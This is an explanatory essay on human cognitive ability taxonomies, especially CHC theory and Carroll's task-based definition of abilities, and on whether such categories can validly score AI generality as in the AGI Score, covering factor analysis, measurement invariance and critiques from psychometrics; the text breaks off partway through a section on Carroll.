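# Human ability taxonomies as classifications of tasks, and what they can show when AI generality is scored

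## How categories from human ability testing came to be used to score AI

An ability taxonomy is a list of broad cognitive abilities, such as reasoning, memory and visual processing, with narrower abilities under each. Psychologists developed the main ones during the twentieth century from people's scores on batteries of mental tests, and school psychologists still use them to choose and interpret such tests. The most widely used is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. Since 2025, AI researchers have used its categories to measure how close a system comes to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with a person's range of mental abilities.

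### From test scores to factors

A taxonomy of this kind starts from a test battery, a set of different tests given to the same large group of people. Researchers compute the correlation between scores on each pair of tests. A correlation of 1 means that the two scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that a high score on one test doesn't help predict whether the score on the other is high or low. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman found that scores on school-like tasks correlate positively, so people who do well on one tend to do well on the rest. *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence and robotics*, Kyllonen's chapter for the OECD, reports that later researchers found the same for practically any pair of cognitive tests. In PISA, the OECD's tests of school pupils, scores for mathematics, verbal skills, science and problem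 solving correlate at .8 to .9.

Factor analysis is a statistical method that explains many such correlations by a smaller number of underlying dimensions, called factors. In its simplest form it treats a person's score on test *i* as

score*ᵢ* = λ*ᵢ* × F + e*ᵢ*

where F is the person's standing on the factor, λ*ᵢ* (the test's loading) is the strength of the link between factor and test, and e*ᵢ* is whatever is peculiar to that test, including luck on the day. If two tests have one factor in common and nothing else, the correlation between them equals the product of their loadings. The analyst sees only the correlations and works back to the loadings.

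Suppose that a few hundred people take four tests, and that the scores correlate like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Vocabulary | General knowledge | Number series | Pattern puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | .56 | .28 | .32 |
| General knowledge | .56 | 1 | .25 | .28 |
| Number series | .28 | .25 | 1 | .56 |
| Pattern puzzles | .32 | .28 | .56 | 1 |

A single factor cannot produce this table. If it could, the two products below would be equal, because each would be the product of all four tests' loadings. The correlation of vocabulary with general knowledge, times that of number series with pattern puzzles, is .56 × .56, or .31. The correlation of vocabulary with number series, times that of general knowledge with pattern puzzles, is .28 × .28, or .08.

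Two factors can account for these correlations. Vocabulary loads .8 and general knowledge .7 on the first factor, pattern puzzles load .8 and number series .7 on the second, and the two factors correlate at .5. Vocabulary and general knowledge should then correlate at .8 × .7 = .56, and vocabulary and pattern puzzles at .8 × .5 × .8 = .32. Both values match the table, as do those for the other pairs of tests. The analyst looks at which tests go together and names the first factor "acquired knowledge" and the second "reasoning", since the calculation yields only numbers.

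Because the two factors are themselves correlated, the analyst can repeat the procedure on them. A more general factor on which knowledge and reasoning each load about .71 would account for their correlation of .5. This process produces hierarchies of abilities, with many narrow factors at the bottom and one general factor at the top.

Factor analysis depends on differences between people. If everyone in the group had the same vocabulary score, vocabulary would correlate with nothing and would drop out of the analysis, however many words they all knew. The result also depends on which tests are included. Kyllonen quotes the psychologist Wendy Johnson, who helped build a competing model, as saying that factor analysis "spits back at us only what we put into it". The correlations also don't establish what causes them. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson proposed that each test draws on a sample of many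 small mental "bonds". Two tests would then correlate because their samples overlap, even if no single mental component corresponded to the factor.

### Carroll's three levels and CHC theory

Spearman explained test scores with one general factor plus a factor specific to each test. In 1938 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone gave a wider range of tests to college students and found a set of narrower factors, including verbal comprehension, number facility, associative memory and perceptual speed. Hierarchical models later reconciled the two findings by allowing a test score to depend on both a general factor and a narrower one. In 1966 Cattell and Horn distinguished fluid ability (reasoning about unfamiliar problems) from crystallised ability (what a person has learned), and in later work Horn arrived at about 80 narrow abilities under eight broad ones.

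By the 1980s there were hundreds of such studies, which used different tests and samples, and different labels for what might have been the same factor. Carroll gathered more than 460 datasets from almost a century of research, reanalysed them using a common procedure, and published the results in 1993 as *Human Cognitive Abilities*. The reanalysis was statistical, but Carroll still had to decide when a factor in one study matched a factor in another, mostly through what Kyllonen calls "informed but subjective judgements" of how far their content overlapped.

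Carroll arranged the factors on three levels, or strata:

- Narrow abilities, at the bottom, each cover a small family of similar tests. Induction, the discovery of a rule from examples, is one.
- Broad abilities, in the middle, number eight in Carroll's version: fluid intelligence, crystallised intelligence, general memory and learning, visual perception, auditory perception, retrieval, cognitive speediness and processing speed. Each covers between 4 and 14 narrow abilities. Fluid intelligence, for instance, takes in induction, sequential reasoning, quantitative reasoning and speed of reasoning.
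- General ability stands alone at the top. Across models of this family, by Kyllonen's account, it accounts for 30 to 70% of the differences between people on any given test.

CHC theory merges this scheme with Cattell and Horn's. The merger grew out of work on a commercial battery, the Woodcock-Johnson tests. At a 1985 meeting about revising the battery, Horn presented the fluid-crystallised model to an audience that included Carroll. Around 2000, Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who worked on the battery, combined the two lists. The two schemes did not fit together perfectly, since Horn rejected the general factor that Carroll insisted on. Horn also counted quantitative knowledge as a broad ability, while Carroll had placed quantitative reasoning under fluid intelligence, and CHC theory followed Horn on this point. Its proponents have kept revising the list, which usually has nine or ten core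 broad abilities and some others for touch, smell and movement.

Most of the major intelligence tests that a psychologist gives one person at a time now follow CHC theory, explicitly or implicitly, but its scientific standing is more contested. Kyllonen reports complaints that it contains too many abilities with too little justification, relies on one company's tests, and gives too little weight to the general factor, which often explains more of the differences in scores than the broad abilities do. Johnson's competing model, with verbal, perceptual and image-rotation factors under the general one, fits some datasets a little better. Kyllonen wanted a list of abilities to base tests of AI and robots on, and concluded that CHC theory and its relatives may be good enough because they are fairly complete, reasonably short, and clear about what each ability involves.

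### The AGI Score

The best-known attempt to use the list in this way came after a dispute about large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) traces that dispute to "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", in which Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues argued that OpenAI's GPT-4 showed a form of general intelligence because it could solve new problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. There was no agreed standard for "general" when they made the claim. In October 2025, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, a group of 33 that includes McGrew, proposed a standard in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as a system that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", where versatility means breadth and proficiency means depth. They use CHC theory to measure this and produce an AGI Score, a total from 0 to 100%,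 where 100% counts as AGI.

The score has ten categories, which Hendrycks and colleagues weighted at 10% each to favour breadth. Most of them match a CHC broad ability fairly directly. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares the two lists and finds the clearest match between on-the-spot reasoning and fluid reasoning. It also notes that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory domains. They left these out because they wanted to measure a mind, not the quality of its sensors and limbs.

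Hendrycks and colleagues base the score on a long set of task specifications with sample questions, not on a fixed exam. Anyone can give a system the tasks by hand and judge the answers. For some tasks, they add a pass mark on an existing test. A system earns the 2% for common sense only if it scores above 85% on one public dataset about everyday physical situations and above 80% on another about ordinary moral judgements, with no partial credit and no web search. In science, the top grade on an American Advanced Placement exam, which secondary-school pupils take for university credit, is enough to show proficiency in a subject. Proficiency in one of physics, chemistry and biology earns 1%, and proficiency in two or all three earns 2%. A score of 4 out of 6 on the essay section of the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate study, earns all 3% for writing.

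The paper usually treats a good result on a dataset as necessary but not sufficient for credit. Companies sometimes train models on material close to the test questions, so evaluators should also reword the questions or substitute similar ones. The paper also acknowledges that some specifications are looser than others, and that two graders may give the same system different scores.

They graded two models themselves: GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from August 2025.

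| Category | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the Big Five personality traits | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a paragraph | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a card-sorting rule from feedback | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
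| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; do not invent facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Pick out the rotated copy of a shape | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy as much of a text as possible in a minute | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

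In some places, the paper also gives GPT-5 a total of 58%. The extra point comes from working memory, which is scored as 5% in the summary table and 4% in the detailed breakdown.

Much of the 30-point rise reflects new kinds of input. The graded version of GPT-4 could not handle images or sound, and the visual and auditory categories together account for 10 of the points. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, a commentary co-written by one of the paper's authors, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) name image and audio support, mathematics and a larger context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) as the main improvements. By the paper's figures, though, the largest category gain was in on-the-spot reasoning, from 0 to 7. Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage. They kept nothing from one session to the next, so neither could answer a question about the previous day's conversation.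 Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

The figures are now old for this field. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website, and they appear not to have published an official score for any later model. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, still uses the 2025 table. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, announced that AGI had arrived, without naming a test. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) compared the model's results with a long list of proposed tests and noted that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted. One of those results suggests how outdated the 2025 profile may be.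 On ARC-AGI-3, in which a system has to work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning from step to step. This test belongs to the ARC-AGI series, which Hendrycks and colleagues had counted under on-the-spot reasoning, an area where GPT-5 still lost points.

Like the AGI Score, *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) scores AI systems on domains from CHC theory. It uses five domains and gives a system 0, 0.5 or 1 in each. One of the five is sensory and motor ability, which the AGI Score leaves out, so two teams can start from the same theory of human abilities and end up with different lists for machines. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) distinguishes CHC theory, which originated independently in research on people, from the later choices made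 to apply it to AI, such as how to adapt the tests, what weights to use and what standard a system must meet to be certified as AGI.

The century of human data therefore isn't enough to validate the score by itself. How much it supports the score depends on whether the categories sort tasks or describe minds. Carroll defined an ability by the tasks it covers. Hendrycks and colleagues write of deficits in "cognitive machinery", which sounds like a claim about what is inside the system. What, then, can a score built on such categories show about how general an AI system is?

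## The objection that human ability categories misdescribe machines

Several psychologists and AI researchers object to describing machines in terms from human ability testing. A score labeled "fluid reasoning" suggests that the machine has whatever people with high reasoning scores have, and the critics think the testing doesn't support this. Some point out that factors describe how people differ from one another, which may have little to do with what goes on inside any one person. Others stress that psychologists calibrate the tests on people, so a machine's scores may mean something else. Another argument is that language models differ from people in ways that could change which abilities correlate.

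### Differences between people

The argument about differences is older than language models. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) asked what a factor such as general intelligence can explain. A factor is a latent variable, a quantity that researchers infer from scores because they cannot observe it directly. Borsboom and his colleagues accepted that differences in general intelligence may cause differences in scores across a population. In their view, this does not support a statement about one person, such as that Einstein's intelligence caused him to answer a question correctly. The data behind the factor are comparisons between people, usually made at a single time, and contain no information about how anyone arrived at an answer.

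They imagine Einstein completing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the numbers, holds them in working memory, draws on what he knows about addition, tries some rules, sees that each number is the sum of the two before it, and writes 13. This account includes perception, working memory, long-term memory and insight, but not general intelligence, because psychologists introduced that concept to explain why Einstein scores higher than somebody else. Two people with equal intelligence may also fail the same puzzle for different reasons. One may forget the patterns, and the other may have trouble imagining them rotated.

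An invented example shows how much the pattern between people can differ from the pattern within a person. Three people take a number-series test and a pattern-puzzle test on each of three days. Each cell gives the number-series score first.

| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 and 6 | 5 and 5 | 6 and 4 |
| Ben | 9 and 11 | 10 and 10 | 11 and 9 |
| Carla | 14 and 16 | 15 and 15 | 16 and 14 |

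A researcher who tests everyone on Monday finds a correlation of 1 between the two tests, and would find the same on Tuesday or Wednesday. A single reasoning factor behind both tests is a natural explanation, and it describes the group correctly, but it is wrong about how each person's scores move together. A researcher who follows only Ann finds a correlation of −1. Whenever her series score goes up, her puzzle score goes down by the same amount, perhaps because she divides a fixed amount of effort between the tests. Ben and Carla show the same pattern.

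In *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures of cognitive abilities*, Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) had 101 adults aged 20 to 31 take nine tests of perceptual speed, working memory and episodic memory (recalling lists and positions) on about 100 days each. They measured how each person's nine scores rose and fell together from day to day. These patterns varied from person to person and differed greatly from the pattern across people. The general factor was much weaker within people than between them.

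This is weaker evidence against ability categories than it might seem. Some causes of differences between people, such as genes, do not change from one day to the next, so they cannot show up in daily fluctuations. If a person had a single reasoning component that worked equally well every day, the study would have missed it. Practice also changed what some of the tests measured. The working-memory tests correlated at .82 to .96 with a standard measure of reasoning before the hundred days, and at only .50 to .68 afterwards. Still, the results make it hard to defend treating the structure of differences between people as a picture of how one person's mind is organised.

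The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected that a cause in a population must be a cause in at least some of its members. If differences in intelligence cause IQ scores to differ, then a change in John's intelligence should change John's score. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, replied that a factor score is only a position relative to other people. An IQ of 115 means that John scores higher than about 84% of the population. If everyone else improved, he could fall to 100 without changing. If everyone except John died, he would no longer have a position on the factor, although he would still have answered 40 questions correctly. Borsboom does not find this a satisfying view of intelligence. He concedes that Weinberger's conclusion is plausible in practice, and that the search for "genes for intelligence" hardly makes sense if intelligence is only a matter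 of relative position. He claims that the statistics do not require locating the factor inside the individual.

The inference from a factor to an inner process is even weaker for a machine, because the machine was not among the people whose differences produced the factors and it belongs to no obvious group of machines. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, describe the general factor as a feature of a sample, not of any agent in it, and call the notion of a population "elusive" for artificial agents. They also point out that test makers leave out questions that everybody or nobody can answer. A list of abilities built from factors could therefore omit one that all healthy adults have to the same degree, even if machines lack it.

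Giving the same answer when the wording changes slightly may be an ability of this kind. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, describes an experiment on moral dilemmas with options labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2". Relabelling them "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences. People are not perfectly consistent either, but lists of human abilities have no heading for this kind of consistency.

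### Tests calibrated on people

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, instead criticize the tests themselves. They argue that a psychological test is a measuring instrument that its makers have adjusted to a particular population. A heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm may display a number, but the robot has no pulse, so the number does not measure its condition.

The adjustment takes several rounds. Test makers start with a theory of the trait, write questions that should reflect it, and give them to a sample of the people they want to measure. They then use factor analysis to check whether each question loads on the intended trait, and they revise the set until it does. The test is ready to score individuals only after this work. Sühr and colleagues identify two things that can go wrong when someone gives the finished test to a language model:

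- *Population mismatch* means that the model does not belong to the population on which the makers calibrated the test, such as English-speaking adults. The loadings may be different for the model. A puzzle that reflects reasoning in people might mostly reflect, in a model, how many similar puzzles were in its training data.
- *Construct mismatch* means that the trait itself may not carry over. Psychologists arrived at their traits by studying creatures with human bodies and social lives. Even if the loadings happened to match, the regularities worth naming in a language model could be different ones.

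Psychologists have a formal condition for using one test on two groups, called measurement invariance. Sühr and colleagues take their definition from a 1993 paper by William Meredith:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the test score, ξ is the trait the test should measure, y is a particular level of that trait, and g is the test-taker's group. The vertical bar means "given that", and F is the cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability of a score at or below a given value. The left side is the distribution of scores for people in group g at trait level y, and the right side is the distribution for everyone at that level. The two must be equal at every trait level and for every score. Someone who already knows a test-taker's trait level should not be able to predict the score any better by learning the group.

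Suppose a test presents arithmetic problems as long stories in English. Among people with equal arithmetic ability, 70% of native speakers solve one problem, but only 50% of non-native speakers do. Invariance fails because the problem partly measures English, so a lower score does not necessarily mean weaker arithmetic.

In practice, researchers often check the condition with a version of the factor equation:

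X*ᵢ* = α*ᵢ* + λ*ᵢ* × ξ + ε*ᵢ*

X*ᵢ* is now the score on a single question, and ξ and ε*ᵢ* replace F and e*ᵢ*. The new term α*ᵢ* is a baseline, the expected score when the trait is at zero. Researchers estimate the loadings and baselines separately in each group and compare them. If the loadings agree but the baselines differ, a rise in the trait has the same effect on the score in both groups, but one group has a higher expected score at the same level of the trait. Comparing the groups' scores directly would then be misleading.

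Sühr and colleagues made such a comparison between people and GPT-4, using a test of personality rather than ability. One item asks whether the respondent is someone who "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". It is supposed to load on open-mindedness and on none of the test's other four traits. In a sample of 470 people, its loading on open-mindedness was .60, so the trait explained about 36% of the variation in answers (.60 squared). The team then gave GPT-4 the questionnaire 100 times, on a setting that allows the answers to vary. The loading was .25, or about 6% of the variation. None of the five loadings reached .3, the usual threshold, so the item was not a good indicator of any trait in GPT-4.

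This is thin evidence about ability tests, because personality items ask for a self-description while ability questions have right answers. GPT-4 is also an old model, and the team had to drop 18 of the 60 items because it answered them identically every time. More fundamentally, the human loading describes how 470 people differ from each other, while the GPT-4 loading describes how one model's answers vary between runs. Schmiedek and colleagues found that patterns between people differ from patterns within one person, so a person who filled in the questionnaire 100 times might show a mismatch too.

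Sühr and colleagues concede that treating one model as a population is disputable. The alternative, treating each model as an individual, requires a representative sample of models, and nobody has settled what that would be. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many are variants of a few originals. Hendrycks and colleagues graded two models for the AGI Score, far too few to estimate a factor loading.

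Invariance can also fail between models. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic subjects, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A developer who trains a model further on legal questions can raise its average score without making it more generally intelligent.

Lin reaches a similar position from the professional standards for psychological testing, which treat validity as a property of a particular interpretation of scores, not of the test itself. A scale that is valid for people is not necessarily valid for a language model that can give plausible answers to it. Stable scores do not solve the problem. A clinical thermometer in boiling water shows the top of its scale every time, which gives little information about the water's temperature. Lin is especially concerned about "mechanistic substitution", in which a model produces the expected answer by a different process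 from the one the interpretation assumes. For example, a model might agree that it feels anxious in social situations because those words often occur together in text.

The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, applies the same worry to ability tests. IQ tests and professional exams may work well for people but still rest on assumptions that are false of AI systems, which can memorise far more and may find shortcuts in the questions. Mitchell and a colleague took puzzles of the form "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" and altered the alphabet by reordering some letters or using symbols instead of letters. People solved the altered puzzles about as well as the originals, but GPT-3 and some later GPT models did substantially worse on them. Newer systems may well handle both versions, but for the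 GPT models that did worse, a good score on the ordinary puzzles did not mean what it does for a person.

### How language models differ from people

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, Kearns (2025) criticises the use of CHC theory by name. Kearns concludes that researchers cannot expect to apply the whole theory to language models without distorting it, because people and language models are "different cognitive systems".

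If the test questions were in a model's training data, its score under a heading such as reasoning partly reflects memory. Rewording the questions is meant to reduce this problem, called contamination, in the AGI Score. People can also see test questions in advance, so models differ from people here in degree.

Scaling laws raise a harder problem. When developers increase a model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), training data and computation in the right proportions, its errors in predicting text fall smoothly and predictably. Scores on many other tests rise with size too. Larger models therefore tend to do better on almost every test, which is enough to make the tests correlate across models. A factor analysis of their scores could yield a strong general factor that mainly reflects size, a design choice the developer already knows. Kearns interprets the dominant factor in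 an analysis of 4,395 models this way.

The contrast with people may again be overstated. Age raises children's scores on nearly all ability tests, so test makers compare children of the same age. Researchers could similarly compare models of the same size. However, Kearns also doubts that the available models form a population from which anyone can generalise. Companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests. The set of models also changes much faster than any human population, so a grouping of abilities that held among last year's models might not hold among this year's.

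Fluid reasoning is an example of a human category that could misdescribe a machine. Psychologists group induction with sequential and quantitative reasoning partly because people who are good at one tend to be good at the others. If a model's success at each depended mainly on how many similar problems it had been trained on, a researcher could still add up the three results and call the total fluid reasoning, but the pattern that helped justify the grouping in people would be missing.

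Kearns did not test CHC theory. The thesis analyses 19 tasks from a single benchmark, and the remark about CHC theory comes in a discussion of what the results imply. One of its suggestions for further work is a type of factor analysis in which researchers specify the abilities in advance, from theory, and test whether the scores fit. CHC theory could supply the hypothesis for such a test, so Kearns's objection to assuming that the human categories apply still allows for testing whether they do.

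### Which claims the arguments threaten

GPT-5 earned 7 of the 10 points for on-the-spot reasoning in the AGI Score. All three arguments weaken the inference that it therefore has fluid reasoning, the same trait that people have, although none of them proves that it doesn't. Borsboom and colleagues give reason to doubt that the fluid reasoning factor corresponds to a single process even in people. Sühr and colleagues adopt a strict definition under which a test is valid only if the attribute exists and changes in it cause changes in the score, and GPT-5's 7 points don't establish either condition.

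Experiments can provide better evidence for a category than correlations alone. Sühr and colleagues give the example of working memory, which psychologists accepted as distinct from short-term memory after decades of experiments. The argument about differences between people is therefore strongest against categories that rest only on correlations. Researchers also have an advantage with machines, because they can change a model's parameters, data or context and observe how its answers change.

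Someone else might use the 7 points to compare GPT-5 with a person. A claim that the two have the same amount of reasoning ability depends on measurement invariance, and the AGI Score provides no evidence of that. Comparing their results on the tasks themselves assumes much less, because a machine and a person can each answer 40 questions correctly whatever the rest of the population does. Sühr and colleagues accept that comparing models with people on human tests can help show what the models can do, and that leaderboards are useful for ranking models. But they warn that a machine's lead over people on one task may not carry over to another.

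Using the list only to organise tasks is the hardest practice to refute. Kearns comes closest, because if machines that do well on one task under a heading do not tend to do well on the others, a subtotal hides which tasks a machine can do, and headings derived from machines might be more informative. Lin would adapt some human constructs into "computational analogs", which play the same role in a theory but may work by a different mechanism. A researcher can still record, under the heading "induction", which problems a machine solves when it has to find a rule from examples. To rule this out, the critics would have to show that "induction" has no meaning apart from the pattern of human scores in which psychologists found it.

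## Carroll's definition of an ability by the tasks it covers

Carroll wanted a heading like "induction" to mean more than a pattern of scores. In a 1987 chapter on the analysis of abilities, written while he was still working through the old datasets, he proposed to define an ability by whatever makes some tasks of a given kind harder than others. This definition is attractive to anyone who wants to use the human categories to score machines. If the categories sort problems by their demands, meaning the features a solver has to cope with to succeed, they may imply nothing about how the solver copes. This is the task reading of an ability taxonomy. On the rival mechanism reading, the categories name processes or components inside the solver. Carroll's writing supports both readings, sometimes on the same page.

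### From factors to classes of tasks

Factor analysis did not give Carroll a definition of an ability, because the analyst still had to interpret the factors. Analysts usually compared the tests that load highly on a factor with those that hardly load on it, and inferred what the first group had in common. Carroll (1986), in *Defining Abilities through the Person Characteristic Function*, called this procedure largely subjective.

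The dictionary didn't help Carroll either, because it defined ability as being able to do something and "able" as having sufficient ability. He kept only the phrase "ability to perform something" and took the "something" to be a class of tasks. People with athletic ability do well at a variety of athletic tasks, but a good basketball player may be an ordinary sprinter and a good pianist may not compose at all, so there must be many such classes.

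Carroll wrote that correlations between test scores yield "information on the classification of the tasks that call for different abilities". If scores on number series and pattern puzzles correlate, a psychologist can report this as a fact about people, but Carroll also took it to show that the two tests belong in one class. The classification is based on the scores of the people who took the tests, so it is a classification of tasks for those people.

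Carroll thought it unreliable to sort tasks by inspection instead of by people's scores. A test whose questions all concern English spelling seems to measure spelling ability, but there could be more than one such ability. Spatial tasks also look alike, yet the research he knew of pointed to several spatial abilities.

Carroll was less concerned with where a performance came from. He used "ability" to cover both aptitude, a capacity for future achievement, and what a person has already learned. He said that defining an ability need not involve discussing how much of it comes from genes and how much from learning. By that standard, a language model's reliance on training data would not by itself rule out an ability. But Carroll was setting aside the origin of a performance, which differs from the process that produces it.

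### A curve for each person

A class of tasks can define an ability only if the tasks have some internal order. Carroll took this idea from David Walker, a Scottish educational psychologist who wrote about it in the 1930s. Walker called a test "unig" if people who could do its harder tasks could also do the easier ones, and people who failed the easier ones also failed the harder ones. He called other tests "hig", from "higgledy-piggledy". In a unig test, the tasks have the same order of difficulty for everyone, and a person's ability is how far along that order they get.

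In practice people miss some easy tasks and get some hard ones right, so Carroll worked with probabilities. His person characteristic function is a curve showing how one solver's chance of success falls as tasks get harder:

p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp[−1.7*a*(θ − *b*)])

- p is the probability that the person performs the task correctly.
- θ is the person's ability.
- *b* is the difficulty of the task, on the same scale as θ.
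- *a* is the slope, which sets how sharply success falls off as difficulty rises.
- c is the chance that someone with none of the ability succeeds anyway, usually by guessing.

The expression exp[x] means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The constant 1.7 brings the curve close to the S-shaped curve of the normal distribution.

Suppose a person with θ = 1 faces five-option questions, so c = .2, and *a* = 1. On a question of difficulty 2, θ − *b* is −1 and exp[1.7] is 5.47. The fraction is then .8 / 6.47, or .12, and p is .32. The table gives the same person's chances on other questions and shows how they would change if the slope were half as steep.

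| Difficulty of the question | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, *a* = 1 | .97 | .88 | .60 | .32 | .23 |
| Chance of success, *a* = 0.5 | .88 | .76 | .60 | .44 | .32 |

In both rows, p is .60 at difficulty 1, where *b* equals θ. The exponent is zero there, so p is c + (1 − c)/2, halfway between the guessing rate and 1. Carroll called this point the person's threshold.

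In item response theory, a standard framework for analysing tests, the same formula describes how success on one fixed question rises with the ability of the people who attempt it. Carroll instead held the person fixed and varied the task, because he wanted researchers to ask what had changed in the tasks when the person began to fail.

Each of a person's answers is either right or wrong, so a plot of them against task difficulty would jump between the two. Carroll (1990), in *Estimating Item and Ability Parameters in Homogeneous Tests*, suggested averaging over people with similar scores. A researcher can also average one person's answers over groups of tasks of similar difficulty. This second method gives a curve for a single test-taker who belongs to no group, which matters for machines because it is hard to say what population they belong to.

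### Pitch, where the scale is physical

Carroll's best example is the 1919 version of the Seashore Sense of Pitch test. A phonograph record plays two tones, and the listener marks whether the second is higher or lower than the first. The test has ten sets of ten questions. The tones differ by 30 hertz (cycles per second) in the easiest set, about a semitone at the pitch used, and by half a hertz in the hardest. Guessing between the two answers gives 50% correct on average, and the threshold is 75% correct.

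Carroll split 1,082 college students into tenths by total score and plotted each tenth's average success against the size of the pitch difference. The top tenth answered almost perfectly when the difference was large and fell to 75% correct only at about 1.25 hertz. The bottom tenth had already fallen to 75% at about 20 hertz. All ten curves had roughly the same shape and slope. The psychologist J. P. Guilford had concluded in 1941 that the test measured three abilities, but Carroll traced that result to statistical artefacts and held that there was essentially one.

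These questions are hard because the tones differ only slightly in pitch, so Carroll could define the ability as telling apart tones that are close in pitch, without guessing at what the test had in common with other tests. The difference in pitch is measured in hertz.

The physical scale also answers part of Borsboom's argument about relative position. A student whose threshold is a difference of 1.25 hertz would still hear that difference if everyone else's hearing improved.

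Most tests have no such scale. The formula contains only the difference between θ and *b*, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves every probability unchanged. So does doubling both and halving the slope. To fix the numbers, Carroll had to set the group's average ability at 0 and its standard deviation at 1. An ability of 1 then means one standard deviation above that group's average, which is again a comparison with other people. A threshold is independent of the group only when someone can describe the tasks' difficulty in terms of the tasks themselves.

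### Blocks and words

Carroll next tried the approach on a test for which nobody yet had such a description. Two colleagues had given a Block Counting test to 119 tenth-grade pupils. Each question shows a drawing of a pile of equal blocks, and the pupil writes down how many there are. High scorers got most of the easy questions right and had little trouble with the hard ones, while low scorers had trouble throughout, so the curves were again regular. But the horizontal axis showed only how many pupils had failed each set of questions.

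He therefore arranged the questions by difficulty and looked for what changed. Two features stood out. The more important was the proportion of blocks hidden behind others. The second, which he called symmetry, was a regularity that lets the pupil calculate instead of counting, for example by seeing a wall of 3 × 3 blocks beside one of 2 × 3 and adding 9 and 6. He illustrated these features with four questions, which the following shares of pupils answered correctly.

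| | Low symmetry | High symmetry |
|---|---|---|
| Many hidden blocks | 39% | 19% |
| Few or no hidden blocks | 100% | 71% |

Carroll concluded that the test chiefly measures the ability to visualise hidden blocks, and secondarily the ability to do simple arithmetic. He suggested that a test with as little symmetry as possible might measure visualisation more purely. His description of the ability is more useful than the label "spatial ability" because a test maker can use it to decide which questions to write. But the evidence for it is modest. He found the features by looking through the questions, not by changing one feature while holding the rest constant, and the piles could also have differed in other ways, such as the number of blocks.

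Carroll's vocabulary example comes from the SAT, the American college admissions test. Fifteen questions each gave a word and asked for its opposite among five options. Carroll looked up how common the given word and the correct answer were in a published count of word frequencies. Together, the two frequencies correlated at .80 with the difficulty of the questions, accounting for about 64% of its variation. With so few questions, chance may have contributed to the fit. Carroll admitted that finding that a vocabulary test measures knowledge of words is hardly surprising, but the analysis also let him describe a score by the words that test-takers at that level tend to know. The top fifth of the 1,920 test-takers had no trouble with "conceal", "stale" or "equilibrium", but tended to have trouble with "partisan", "elicit" and "paucity".

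The vocabulary data also depart from the formula. On most of the harder questions, low scorers did worse than the 20% expected from guessing, because plausible wrong answers attracted them. Students somewhat below average were often the worst affected. Carroll thought the very weakest students knew too little to be drawn to the wrong answers and simply guessed. The success rate on such a question therefore falls and then rises with ability, but under the formula it can only rise.

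The last example, ten SAT questions on verbal analogies, is the most relevant to categories of reasoning. Carroll noticed that even very low scorers had a fairly good chance on a simple question. Their difficulty was therefore not with the idea of an analogy, although people commonly supposed that the questions tested the ability to see one. The hardest question asked for a pair of words related as "barren" is to "productivity". Neither word is rare, but the rule is complicated, because the first is an adjective and the second is an abstract noun for a property opposite to it. The right answer was "innocuous" and "harm", but many students preferred "aberrant" and "change".

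So the questions were hard mainly because the rule was complex, and partly because some words were unfamiliar. Carroll had no scale for the rule's complexity and thought one would be difficult to construct, "though perhaps not impossible". His definition of this ability is therefore far less exact than his definition of pitch discrimination. Evaluators face the same difficulty with "on-the-spot reasoning" in the AGI Score. They can see that a puzzle requires finding a rule, but without a measure of how complex the rule is, they can't say how much of the ability a correct answer demonstrates.

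### Where differences between people come back in

At the end of the 1987 chapter, Carroll explained how a researcher can demonstrate that an ability exists. Each person's chance of success must fall steadily as the tasks get harder, and people must differ in the parameters of that relation, such as their thresholds. He defined the ability separately, by the attributes that make some of the tasks harder than others.

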